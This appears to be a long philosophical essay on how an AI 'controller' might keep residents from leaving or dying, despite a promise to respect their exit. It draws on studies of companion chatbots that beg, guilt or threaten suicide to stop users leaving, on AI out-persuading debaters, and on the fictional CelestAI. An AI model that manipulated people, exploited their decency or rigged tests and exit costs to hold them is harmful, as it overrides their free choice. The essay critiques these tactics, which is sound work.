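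The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in messages. The promise of one more thing made people curious. The other replies made them angry enough to write back, though anger did not make them stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Many were also polite to the chatbot. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving.

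So these replies mostly delayed people who still meant to leave, and by a minute or two. That is a much weaker effect than making someone give up a wish to leave a digital world or to die. But these people had talked with the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the replies worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic seems to need hardly any relationship.

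Begging and grabbing made people more likely to say that they would quit the app, warn others about it, and consider the company liable or deserving of a lawsuit. The promise of one more thing kept people longest but did not significantly raise any of these ratings, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that followed these results would stop begging and keep promising one more thing. A controller would have less to fear from backlash, because its residents cannot switch to a competitor.

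De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote these tactics into their prompts or the models learned them in training. If a model learned them in training, the company might be sincere in denying that it wants to keep anyone from leaving.

### Relationships that were hard to end

A short experiment cannot show what happens after months of attachment. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

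One woman decided to delete her companion app after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. Another participant wanted to leave a service but went back because its characters moved their faces and hands convincingly. A third said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and would not accept her answers. She came to feel that he existed only through their conversations, which made it hard to ignore him.

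The most serious case involved a woman whose AI companion had become insulting and possessive. When she wanted to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Suicide prevention depends on people taking such statements seriously, and a system that uses them to keep a user exploits the user's decency.

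Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They recommend that a companion accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. It had only sixteen participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their experiences, and participants chose which conversations to share. Chen and Hiniker write that the companions "are designed to" hold on to users, but they had no evidence from inside the companies. The companion that threatened suicide was a character a user had created, modelled on a book character with a mental illness, so the platform may not have intended its behaviour. The companions did not always hold people back. The woman who deleted her app had earlier told her companion that she wanted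 to go out and meet people, and it encouraged her, adding that until then she would always have it.

### Persuasion that experts could not match

None of these companions needed to be especially clever. A controller could also use argument, which AI systems have become very good at. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who had a record of persuading others and strong incentives to succeed, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations.

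In the first experiment, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had picked the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research, and stood to win up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

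The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but this narrowed the gap only a little. The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers conclude that the AI won by supplying more information faster.

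A wish to leave that someone has held for decades is probably much harder to change than a view on a policy. But these conversations lasted about fourteen minutes, while a controller would have centuries and would know each resident better than any canvasser knows a stranger. If a resident asked a friend to argue the case for leaving, the friend would be at the same disadvantage as the debaters.

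### Consent by persuasion alone

The novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer known as Iceman, imagines persuasion that works on almost everyone. An AI called CelestAI runs an online game set in the world of *My Little Pony*. The AI's goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and it can do this best by scanning their brains and moving them into the game permanently. As a safeguard, its creator built it to require a person's consent before uploading them.

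CelestAI follows the rule. It learns what each player lacks and offers it to them. For a lonely man, it creates friends who suit him. As more people leave, the outside world loses workers and services, which gives those who remain another reason to follow. Eventually almost everyone has agreed to leave the human world, and they are happy in the new one.

The story is about getting people in, but the same skill at persuasion would keep them there. A controller bound by the model clause could sincerely tell every resident that they were free to leave, and still have nobody go. Iceman makes the case hard to condemn, since the people who agree get much of what they want. But their consent no longer seems to limit what CelestAI does, because it already wanted them to agree when it asked, could predict what would persuade them, and could keep trying until they said yes.

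### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An exit clause cannot simply forbid the controller to talk residents out of leaving. If a woman wants to die because of a crisis, a good friend argues with her, stays with her and gets her help. A controller that kept silent out of respect for her freedom would fail her. But none of the obvious ways to separate help from manipulation works in every case.

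The natural first requirement is honesty, which rules out invented dangers and false claims that a companion will die of grief. But an honest chatbot can still promise one more thing to a user who is leaving, since it may well have something to add. A controller can also truthfully describe every person who left and regretted it, and never mention those who left and did well. The bargainers could demand the whole truth, but someone would have to choose which facts to present, and the controller knows most of them.

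Philosophers often distinguish persuasion, which engages a person's reasoning, from manipulation, which bypasses it. This explains what is wrong with provoking curiosity or anger when someone says goodbye. The distinction is less useful for criticizing the AI that beat the debaters, because it gave people arguments and information, but far more than a human opponent could answer in the time. People who apply the distinction strictly would also have to call too many things manipulation. Music, sleep or a visit from a sister can take away someone's wish to leave without giving her any arguments, and nobody would call them manipulation.

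Suppose the controller asks Nadia afterwards whether she is glad it changed her mind. CelestAI would pass this test every time, because the process that changed her also produced the person who approves of it. Her answer still has some value, since many people who come through a suicidal crisis are sincerely grateful to those who stepped in.

Asking beforehand avoids that problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. A resident might say, while she is well, that if she ever wants to die, the controller should argue with her, call her brother and find her a doctor. Her instructions would then show which influence she accepts. But most people never think to leave such instructions, and some would rule out an experience that would teach them something they'd be glad to know. The controller must also not have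 shaped the instructions, and that would be hard to establish after several centuries.

If Nadia wants to leave because she is lonely, the controller can help her find friends or alter her so that solitude no longer bothers her. Both might be described as making her life better, which seems the clearest case of legitimate influence, but the alteration removes her complaint without addressing its cause. Most cases are clearly one kind or the other. Treatment for depression is harder to classify, because it changes how a person sees her life and is often exactly what she needs. Providing friends can also be a problem if the controller creates them, as CelestAI does, partly to make leaving painful.

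These tests assess one act of influence at a time, so they miss the effect of repetition. Suppose the controller has an honest, kind conversation with a resident every day about her wish to leave, and stops only when she gives it up. If each conversation has a 1% chance of making her give it up for good, the chance that her wish survives a year is about 2.6% (0.99^365). No single conversation is manipulative, and each might be just what a friend would say, but a friend would eventually accept that she means it.

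The bargainers could therefore set a limit in advance on how often and for how long the controller may argue with someone who wants to leave, with more time allowed for a person in crisis. A separate assessment would determine whether the wish is genuine. These rules would protect Nadia once she had asked to leave, but they would do nothing for the 99 residents in the controller's second year, because they never asked.

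## Testing whether the wish to leave is genuine

Suppose Nadia still wants to leave after everything the controller did to change her mind, and she now asks to die. The controller promised to respect her "own free decision", so it has to find out whether her request is one.

The controller has good reasons to check whether a wish to die is genuine. Many such wishes pass, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Someone in a crisis may have an untreated illness, or a loss she will learn to live with. If others let her die, nobody can correct the mistake. Suicide prevention is therefore a serious aim that competes with the right to exit, and the bargainers presumably wanted protection during their own crises as well as protection from the controller.

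A test of someone's ability to decide whether to leave can pass people who lack that ability or fail people who have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes the first error as a moral failure because it leaves people unprotected. The second is also a serious moral failure because it takes away people's power to direct their own lives. A controller that wants people to stay has a motive to worry only about passing people who lack the ability.

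### What doctors test

Doctors and courts usually test competence, the ability to make a particular decision, and leave the wisdom of the decision to the person making it. Most theorists agree that competence requires four abilities:

- communicating a choice
- understanding the relevant facts
- appreciating that those facts apply to oneself
- reasoning about the options, for example by weighing risks and benefits

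Appreciation is the least obvious of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an elderly woman with gangrenous feet. She understood, and could repeat, that her surgeons wanted to amputate because they thought she might die. But she did not believe that she might die, and kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed.

Competence can also change from hour to hour. Some drugs cause confusion until they wear off, so assessors should test people when and where they think most clearly. A controller could give Nadia the same test only when she was exhausted.

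The four abilities may not be enough, however. Researchers interviewed ten young women with anorexia and gave them the most widely used competence test. The women scored about as well as healthy people, even though most intended to keep losing weight at the risk of their lives. One explained, "Although I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to". Depressed patients often do well on such tests too, and critics worry that these patients understand the risks perfectly but no longer care what happens to them. Nadia might pass the test even if a treatable depression were causing her wish to leave.

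The bioethicist Scott Kim would therefore also ask whether the values behind a decision are the person's own. If a woman stopped taking her antidepressants three weeks ago and soon began wanting to die, there is good reason to treat her before accepting her decision. I think this addition is reasonable if the assessor looks for an actual illness with a date of onset, because the assessor can then find in Nadia's favor.

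### A bar that rises with the stakes

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued for a sliding scale, on which a decision requires more competence when a mistake would do more harm. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics needs to understand very little, but one refusing a safe treatment that would save her life needs to understand a good deal. The same patient might be competent to accept that treatment but not to refuse it.

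Critics find it odd to require more competence when more is at stake, since a person's abilities do not change with the consequences of using them. A cooking student who makes nine good omelets in ten is equally skilled whether a bad one would lose her a place at chef school or only spoil her breakfast. Buchanan and Brock can reply that society tests competence to balance people's freedom against their welfare, so it may reasonably ask for better odds when more welfare is at risk.

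Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 works on this dispute. Twenty-two supported a standard of capacity that rises with risk, twelve preferred to keep the standard fixed and demand stronger evidence that the person meets it, and seven supported neither. The philosopher Mark Wicclair, a critic, argues that a movable standard makes respect for competent choices a tautology. An assessor who dislikes a choice can raise the standard until the person fails it, then truthfully claim never to have overruled a competent person.

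Some psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described shifting the threshold for capacity as the danger grew. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have capacity.

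A patient with months to live can lose only those months, which limits how much competence the scale can require. Nadia might otherwise live for ten thousand years, so no human decision has higher stakes than hers, and a controller could conclude that no human being understands enough to make it. Theorists of competence would resist this conclusion, because they accept that any standard must count most ordinary adults as competent most of the time. But the controller could meet that condition by letting residents decide everything else.

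### How sure is sure enough

The version of the scale that demands stronger evidence lends itself to simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that Nadia's wish is mistaken, meaning that she would come to be glad she stayed. If the wish is sound, letting her go spares her B bad years. If it is mistaken, letting her go costs her L good years. Counting a bad year as exactly as important as a good one, the controller should let her go when

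(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

| Bad years spared if the wish is sound (B) | Good years lost if it is mistaken (L) | Let her go if the chance of a mistake is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 | about 91% |

The first row resembles a decision within an ordinary lifespan. In the second, the controller has ended aging, so it must be about 99.9% sure that Nadia is right. Few honest psychiatrists would claim that much certainty about another person's mind. By this reasoning, leaving becomes harder for everyone as the controller makes life better for most people.

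But the second row counts the long future only for the case where Nadia's wish is mistaken. If her wish is sound and the controller keeps her, she faces ten thousand unwanted years, not ten. The third row includes those years, which raises the limit to 50%, and it stays there however long lives become because B and L grow together. Someone who thinks a bad year matters only half as much as a good one would set the limit at about 33%, still far above 0.1%.

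The last row covers a different kind of exit, leaving the controller's territory. If Nadia wanted to move out and could come back after a year, a mistake would do her little harm, so the controller would need almost no test. It could not justify applying the standard it uses for requests to die.

### One more year

A controller can defend a small B by promising to review the case later. If it refuses Nadia today and reviews her request in a year, the refusal seems to give her one bad year at most, as in the fourth row. It must then be 99.99% sure before it lets her go. Suppose it can never be more than 99% sure, because some doubt about another mind always remains. It refuses her this year, then does the same calculation next year and refuses her again.

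Over ten thousand years, these refusals impose an average of 9,900 bad years on her (0.99 × 10,000). Letting her go at the start would have deprived her of an average of 100 good years (0.01 × 10,000). Each refusal looked cautious, but together they did 99 times as much harm as they prevented. The controller mistakenly treated next year's release as a real possibility, when its own reasoning would certainly block that release too.

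Waiting does make sense when it can reveal whether the wish is mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of requests are mistaken at first, that half of the remaining mistaken wishes fade each year, and that sound wishes last. Another year's wait is worthwhile if it can be expected to save more good years than it imposes bad ones. The controller should then wait three or four years if 40 good years are at stake, and twelve if 10,000 are. The stakes are 250 times as high but the wait is only three or four times as long, because the remaining doubt halves with each year that Nadia still wants to go.

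Twelve years is a long time to suffer, and the bargainers might well choose a shorter wait and accept that it would miss some mistakes. Either way, the calculation limits the wait. It doesn't support a controller that has kept a woman waiting for forty years, because the controller would learn almost nothing new from a forty-first, and doubts that more waiting can't reduce are no reason to keep her waiting.

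### When the wish itself counts as proof

The calculation assumes that a sound wish can be told apart from a mistaken one, but some tests make this impossible. If a test treats wanting to die as proof of mental illness, and mental illness as proof that a person cannot decide freely, then anyone who asks to die will fail. Nadia would fail whatever she answered. Her result could not be used to judge whether her wish was sound, because people with sound wishes and people with mistaken ones would all fail.

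The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz (1920–2012) spent much of his career attacking this circular reasoning. In *Death By Prescription*, published in Reason, he writes that people hold two incompatible views of suicide, seeing the decision to die both as part of a person's right to control her fate and as a symptom of disease that justifies treating her by force. In *The Medicalization of Suicide* (2010), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, he adds that the psychiatric system believes patients only when they praise it, and dismisses those who criticize it as lacking insight into their illness. A controller could similarly treat Nadia's complaints about her review as further evidence against her.

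Szasz's *Self-Ownership or Suicide Prevention?* (FEE, 2004) also quotes Marcia Goin, then a recent president of the American Psychiatric Association, as saying that psychiatrists can make contracts with builders and car dealers "but not with patients". She was rejecting agreements in which a psychiatrist promises not to confine a patient who promises not to kill himself, and a doctor might understandably not want to rely on the patient's promise. But the exit clause is also an agreement. If asking to die turns a resident into a patient, and nobody can be bound by an agreement with a patient, then the clause lapses as soon as she invokes it.

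I think Szasz was right about the circle but wrong about the alternative. He held that wanting to die can never justify taking away someone's liberty, so nobody would be allowed to stop a person from killing herself during a psychosis. *A Critique of Thomas S. Szasz's "Myth of Mental Illness"* challenges his belief that the aim of relieving suffering is more open to abuse than that of promoting individual rights, and criticizes his alternative as exceptionally vague.

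He did collect some evidence that people who care about suicide prevention should take seriously. A doctoral student wrote to him about feeling suicidal and telling their parents. The police came and handcuffed the student, who then talked to a psychiatrist for about ten minutes, spent five days in a hospital, and came out more depressed. This is one account, chosen by an opponent of the system. But people who expect such treatment may hide their despair, and then nobody can help them. Residents who knew that any mention of leaving would start an endless review might likewise hide their wish to leave, and nobody could help them either.

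English law tries to stop others from treating a person's choice as proof that she cannot choose. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overrule her. Before treating her as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her, and they may not reach that conclusion "merely because" her decision is unwise. The rule exists partly because doctors used to assume that patients who refused a beneficial treatment must be incapable. Yet a dialysis patient with no hope of a transplant may choose death because she finds her life unbearable, and people who would choose differently can still understand her reasons.

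The word "merely" leaves a loophole. A controller could say that it always looks for distress too, so it never relies on the unwise decision alone. Since nearly everyone who wants to die is distressed about something, this test would exclude almost as many people as the circular one.

A standard based on what most people think would be no safer. The philosopher Bernard Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, although it has helped her before. They would overrule her because most reasonable people would consider her choice irrational. That seems humane in her case, but if nearly all residents enjoy living without end, most of them might also consider it irrational to want to stop, especially if the controller had taught them to think so.

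A diagnosis can also hide circular reasoning. Anorexia is a real and very dangerous illness, but psychiatrists define it partly by an intense desire to be thin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, saying that anorexia causes this desire therefore explains nothing. A controller could call a lasting wish to leave "departure disorder" and then report that the disorder caused every applicant's wish. To avoid this circularity, an assessor needs signs of illness other than the wish, such as delusions, or a depression that also affects sleep, work and friendships.

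### A wiser self that overrules her

A controller might admit that Nadia is competent and still refuse her, arguing that she would want something else if she were wiser. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the best-known form of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). To decide what goals a very powerful AI should be given, he proposed having it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

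He begins with a person who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. If she picks box A and the diamond is in box B, her decision was for A but her volition, in his sense, was for B. Someone who knew this and cared about her would give her box B. Much ordinary kindness works this way. If Nadia asks to die because she wrongly believes her brother is dead, nobody should act on her request before telling her that he is alive.

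In that case Nadia can hear the news and judge it for herself. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her present self. A controller could predict that after another three thousand years of study Nadia would be glad to be alive, for reasons she cannot yet understand. Only the controller could check this. Nadia would have to live through those years for the prediction to come true, and the controller will have plenty of chances to make it come true by changing her.

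Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where the wishes of humanity cohere, to be cautious about concluding that people want something, and to listen carefully for a no. He was not proposing a procedure for refusing one person's request to be left alone, but a controller with a model of Nadia's mind could easily use his theory that way.

The controller would probably not apply the theory evenly. If a predicted self may overrule Nadia's request to go, it may also overrule her neighbor's wish to stay. The neighbor is content and has asked for nothing, but the controller might calculate that a wiser version of him would prefer to be dead. Nobody would let it kill him on that basis. We would say that the decision is his, and that a forecast of it is not a decision. The clause protects Nadia's "own free decision" in the same sense.

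Extrapolation can still help her if the controller uses it to decide what to tell her. If the controller predicts that a certain fact, treatment or experience would change her mind, it can offer her that and see whether it does. If she has listened, tried what she was willing to try and still wants to go, the prediction was wrong or it depended on changing her in ways she has not agreed to.

### What waiting periods do

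Laws on assisted dying give some evidence of how tests and delays affect people. California's End of Life Option Act took effect in June 2016 and applies to terminally ill adults. It originally required them to make two oral requests to a doctor at least 15 days apart. Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, studied its own patients, and HealthDay (2017) reports that 379 of them inquired in roughly the first year and 176 were found eligible.

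A waiting period can defeat a request for aid in dying without anyone refusing it. According to *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly*, from Compassion & Choices, a group that campaigns for such laws, the Kaiser research showed that a third of the patients who asked for aid in dying died before completing the process, including 21% who died during the 15-day wait.

From January 2022, the state cut the wait to 48 hours. Compassion & Choices' *Improvements to California End of Life Option Act Led to 47% Jump* attributes most of that year's 47% rise in use to the change. Other causes may have contributed, and Kaiser Permanente's *California End of Life Option Act* reminds patients that the two requests are not the entire process. But the shorter minimum clearly matters to applicants. The California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025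 Data Report* (2026) shows that 82.5% of the 1,739 people who began the process and received a prescription in 2025 had waited between 48 hours and 14 days. The old rule would have made everyone in that 82.5% wait longer.

Some people who received permission to die did not use it. Of the 1,839 people who received prescriptions that year, doctors reported that 1,159 had used them and 300 had died of their illness or other causes. Some of the 300 may have become too ill to use the prescription, and others may have wanted only to know that they had the choice. A controller that grants a request can likewise leave the last step to the person, who can then change her mind without asking anyone.

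Canada's 2016 assisted dying law required a ten-day wait and then a final confirmation of consent, so a patient who became confused during the wait lost her eligibility. Doctors and nurses interviewed for *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients’ loss of decision-making capacity* believed that the wait made this more likely. Others reported in *Health care providers’ ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* that patients went without pain relief to keep their minds clear. One said that people afraid of losing capacity "pursue it earlier than they need to".

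Canada dropped the ten-day wait in 2021 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. Nearly all the practitioners in *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* welcomed this, since most such patients had thought about the decision for a long time before asking. One preferred the old rule because it gave families time to take in what was happening.

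Nadia is healthy, so she will not die while she waits, and only the controller's decision will end her wait. The fear of failing a later test applies to her more directly. If residents suspect that the controller will make its reviews stricter, some who would rather have stayed another century will ask to leave now. Some people may therefore live longer if they can trust that the exit will remain open.

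Delays also vary with the reason for the request. Belgium requires at least a month between request and death when the request is based on mental illness. *What Domains of Belgian Euthanasia Practice are Governed* reports that some guidelines extend this to six months or a year. A longer wait is easier to defend for these patients than for those in California, because they are not about to die of something else and their wish may well change. The length of the wait is also known in advance.

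### Canada's postponed date

Canadians whose only medical condition is a mental illness have had no such certainty. In 2021 Canada opened assisted dying to people with serious and incurable conditions who were not close to death, but it excluded mental illness on its own for two years to allow time for study. Fakti.bg's *Canada indefinitely postpones assisted dying* describes two later postponements, which moved the end of the exclusion from 2023 to March 2027.

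In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended excluding these patients indefinitely. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, accepted the recommendation on October 7 and introduced a bill later that month. By November 19, members of parliament had voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to a committee for study, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). Unless the House of Commons and the Senate both pass the bill before March 17, 2027, the existing law will make these patients eligible on that day.

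Fraser gave two reasons, according to Boston 25 News' *Canada to indefinitely bar assisted dying* (2026). Doctors do not agree on when a mental illness is irremediable, as the law requires it to be, and many Canadians cannot get adequate mental health care. He worried that this lack of care might lead people to turn to assisted dying. In CityNews' *‘A stab in the back’* (2026), the psychiatrist Sanjeev Sockalingam says that diagnoses change and that even patients who seem resistant to treatment can turn out to have a better outlook. He would want agreed criteria for distinguishing a request for assisted dying from suicidal intent before anyone offered these patients assisted dying.

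The same article describes Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia who has lived with mental illness for more than fifty years. She has seen over twenty psychiatrists and thinks the option should exist for people whom no treatment has helped. Tim Holland, a doctor who provides assisted dying, argues that "irremediable" is hard to define for physical illness as well, since doctors can disagree about when a spreading cancer is incurable. He thinks the judgment is harder for depression but possible for both. The advocacy group Dying With Dignity Canada expects very few people would qualify. Global News' *Canada won’t expand MAID for mental illness alone, minister says* also reports the group's complaint that the committee chose not to hear from people with mental disorders who wanted to explain why they would apply.

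Both sides have a strong case. If the law allows assisted death before psychiatrists can tell which patients will recover, some who would have recovered will die, but if it waits, people like Marr may suffer for the rest of their lives because of uncertainty about other patients. Canada is at least deciding the matter openly. Members of parliament have to vote, the government has said what it is doing, and a woman with bipolar disorder is challenging the exclusion in court.

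A controller could give both of Fraser's reasons, but they would be weaker coming from it. Experts may never agree about when a condition is beyond remedy, so a promise to wait for consensus could postpone Nadia's exit forever. The controller also runs the clinics, so it can treat residents who ask to die because they lack care. Their lack of care is no reason to keep residents whom treatment has not helped.

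## Raising the price of leaving and closing off destinations

A controller may accept that a resident has decided freely to leave and still make her lose so much by leaving that she stays. The model clause forbids the controller to "hinder or penalize" her, but it doesn't specify which losses are penalties or what happens if she has nowhere to go.

Suppose a resident named Ruth wants to move to an independent settlement outside the controller's territory. Let I be the value to her of life inside, O the value of life outside, and C the exit cost, meaning everything she loses or has to bear because she leaves. She goes if

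O − C > I.

If O is 60, C is 5 and I is 50, leaving is worth 55 to her and staying is worth 50, so she leaves. The controller can keep her by lowering O by ten or by raising either C or I by ten.

| What the controller changes | Value of leaving (O − C) | Value of staying (I) | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 50 | Leaves |
| Raises the exit cost to 15 | 45 | 50 | Stays |
| Lowers the value of life outside to 50 | 45 | 50 | Stays |
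| Raises the value of life inside to 60 | 55 | 60 | Stays |

An inspector who counted departures could not tell the last three rows apart. But if the controller improves life inside, Ruth gains by staying and can still leave on the old terms. The other two changes make leaving worse for her and give her nothing in return. So a first attempt at a rule is to ignore I and ask whether the controller has reduced O − C.

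Under that rule, too many changes count as wrongs. A new safety standard for ships may raise Ruth's fare, or the settlement may become a worse place because its only doctor moved inside to be near a sister, without anyone wronging Ruth. The rule can also miss a penalty that looks like a benefit. Suppose the controller gives Ruth a bonus of 2 a year that she forfeits if she leaves. After three years her exit cost has risen from 5 to 11, leaving is worth 49, and she stays. The bonus might be a generous reward for long residence, but if the controller funded it by cutting her wages by 2 a year, the money she would forfeit is her own savings.

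A one-time exit cost is less of a deterrent to people who live very long. If life outside would be better for Ruth by 10 units every year, she would need a century to recover an exit cost of 1,000. Someone with forty years left would stay, but Ruth doesn't age, so the cost would be minor to her if she could pay it. A controller that wanted to keep such people for good would therefore do better to make the destination worse, because that loss recurs every year.

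The model fits people who want to die less well than people who are moving, because death leaves no life outside to value. A controller cannot penalize someone after she has died, so any penalty would have to fall on the people she left behind. English law once punished families this way. If a coroner's jury found that a person had deliberately killed himself, the Crown could take his goods. Juries often avoided this by finding that he had been insane, and Parliament abolished the forfeiture in 1870. Offering someone treatment and company is a better way to prevent suicide than threatening her children's home.

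### Threats, offers and baselines

If the controller tells Ruth that she will lose something by leaving, it may be threatening her or only stating the limits of its generosity. Robert Nozick tried to separate threats from offers in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, a proposal is a threat if it would make the consequences of a person's choice worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better.

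Nozick recognized that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every day, then one day proposes not to beat him tomorrow if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, because the slave should not be facing a beating at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines conflict, we should perhaps use the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

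Suppose the controller gives its residents a treatment that stops aging, and tells Ruth it will end her treatment if she leaves. Whether this is a penalty depends on the baseline we compare her loss against.

| Baseline | What Ruth would have | What ending the treatment amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Her life inside as it is now | The treatment | A penalty |
| Life as it was when people made the agreement | No treatment | The end of a benefit |
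| A world in which the controller never governed | Whatever medicine people had developed without it | Nobody can say |
| What the controller owes her | The treatment, if the controller owes it to people it does not govern | A penalty only if it does |

The controller will presumably prefer the second row. If it has governed for a thousand years, it can compare anyone who leaves with someone who lived a millennium ago. By that comparison, nearly anything it takes from her is a benefit she never had a right to. But people would have made progress without the controller during those thousand years. They might have learned to stop aging by themselves, especially if the controller had not hired all their scientists. The third row is therefore the fairest comparison in principle, but it is also the hardest to use because nobody has seen that world.

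Nozick's suggestion would favor Ruth, who prefers the baseline on which she keeps the treatment. I think it favors her too much. She would also prefer a baseline on which the controller kept cooking her dinner after she left, but no one would call it a penalty if the dinners stopped.

We can often judge a particular benefit without finding the right baseline for everything. If the treatment is a pill and the controller could give Ruth a century's supply for almost nothing, its refusal is hard to explain except as a way to keep her. If the treatment needs a hospital that exists only inside, the controller can honestly say that it can't send the hospital with her. Even then, it would matter whether residents once had their own hospitals and closed them because the controller promised to look after everyone.

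### Who should bear the cost

The political philosopher Brian Barry sorted exit costs by what a liberal state can and should do about them. In *Culture and Equality* (2001) he divided them into three kinds:

- Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself, so no state could remove them. Someone who leaves a church can no longer take part in it as a member.
- Associative costs come from choices that other people are entitled to make. Her former friends may stop inviting her to dinner, and a liberal state should not force them to continue.
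- External costs are losses that other people have no right to impose on her, such as dismissal from an ordinary job because she changed her religion. The state should prevent these or make up for them.

If Ruth leaves, she can no longer vote on the domain's affairs, and some of her friends may be too hurt to write. The clause can hardly protect her from either loss. But if the controller keeps her savings, that is an external cost and plainly a penalty.

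Barry's categories are harder to apply when one institution controls so much of people's lives. Ruth's friends may want to write to her but can't, because every message passes through the controller, which delivers none to the outside. She loses them just as she would if they had shunned her, though none of them chose this. The controller may also have taught residents for generations that people who leave are selfish. A friend who then breaks off contact acts freely, but the controller is still partly responsible. Barry also relied on a state that stands above churches and employers and can restrain them, whereas a controller that fills all these roles would have to restrain itself.

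One can also classify exit costs by whether the parties share them fairly, rather than by their source. In *The right to a fair exit*, Rouméas (2023) argues that people who end an association should not face costs that are excessive (too high) or undue (not theirs to bear). The classic liberal right of exit mainly protects people from excessive costs. Adding undue costs allows Rouméas to address complaints about who bears the costs, and she applies the idea to divorces, employment contracts and disputed departures from religious associations. She wants states to monitor exits and provide resources for them, so that people who leave have adequate options and both sides bear a fair share of the costs.

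A cost can be undue without being excessive. Suppose the controller charges Ruth a small fee purely out of spite, which raises her exit cost from 5 to 6. Leaving is still worth 54, so she goes. Nobody could call the fee excessive, and the inequality would not detect it, but it is undue and the clause forbids it. Conversely, a father who leaves may owe years of support to a child who stays, which can be a heavy cost that he still ought to bear. Kukathas holds that even a high cost leaves the right to exit intact, so he would have no use for the category of undue costs, but a clause that bans penalties needs something like it.

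Long membership creates further obligations. In *Exit as legitimacy*, Lord (2023) discusses Britain's departure from the European Union and asks when leaving becomes so difficult that the right to leave is no longer meaningful. He says a departing state is constrained by what is feasible and by the obligations it has accumulated as a member. Britain agreed to pay its share of the spending commitments the Union had made while Britain was a member, which seems fair because Britain had helped make them.

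The same principle could trap Ruth. If the controller records a debt of 1 unit for each year of medical care, she owes 1,000 after a thousand years, although no single charge was unreasonable. Britain's government could read the budgets before approving them and had lawyers to dispute the bill, but Ruth may have had no other doctor and no say in the price. A debt that grows with every year of residence also makes leaving hardest for the people who have been there longest, who may have the best reasons for wanting a change.

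### Hofer v. Hofer

The Supreme Court of Canada decided a dispute of this kind in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and own nothing individually. Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God. The men asked the courts to wind up the colony and give them a share of its assets. The Supreme Court upheld the expulsion and held that former members had no claim to a proportionate share (Esau, *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*).

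Justice Ritchie regarded the colony as an arm of the church rather than a commercial partnership, so its property existed for Hutterite purposes and nobody outside the faith could claim part of it. The colony's articles of association said the same, and the men seeking a share had accepted them. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rules made this almost impossible for its members.

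Esau writes that most people who lose a dispute over a church building still have their own homes, but a Hutterite usually lives and works in the colony from birth to death. Unless the colony gives him something when he leaves, he takes only the skills he has learned there, which may not be useful elsewhere.

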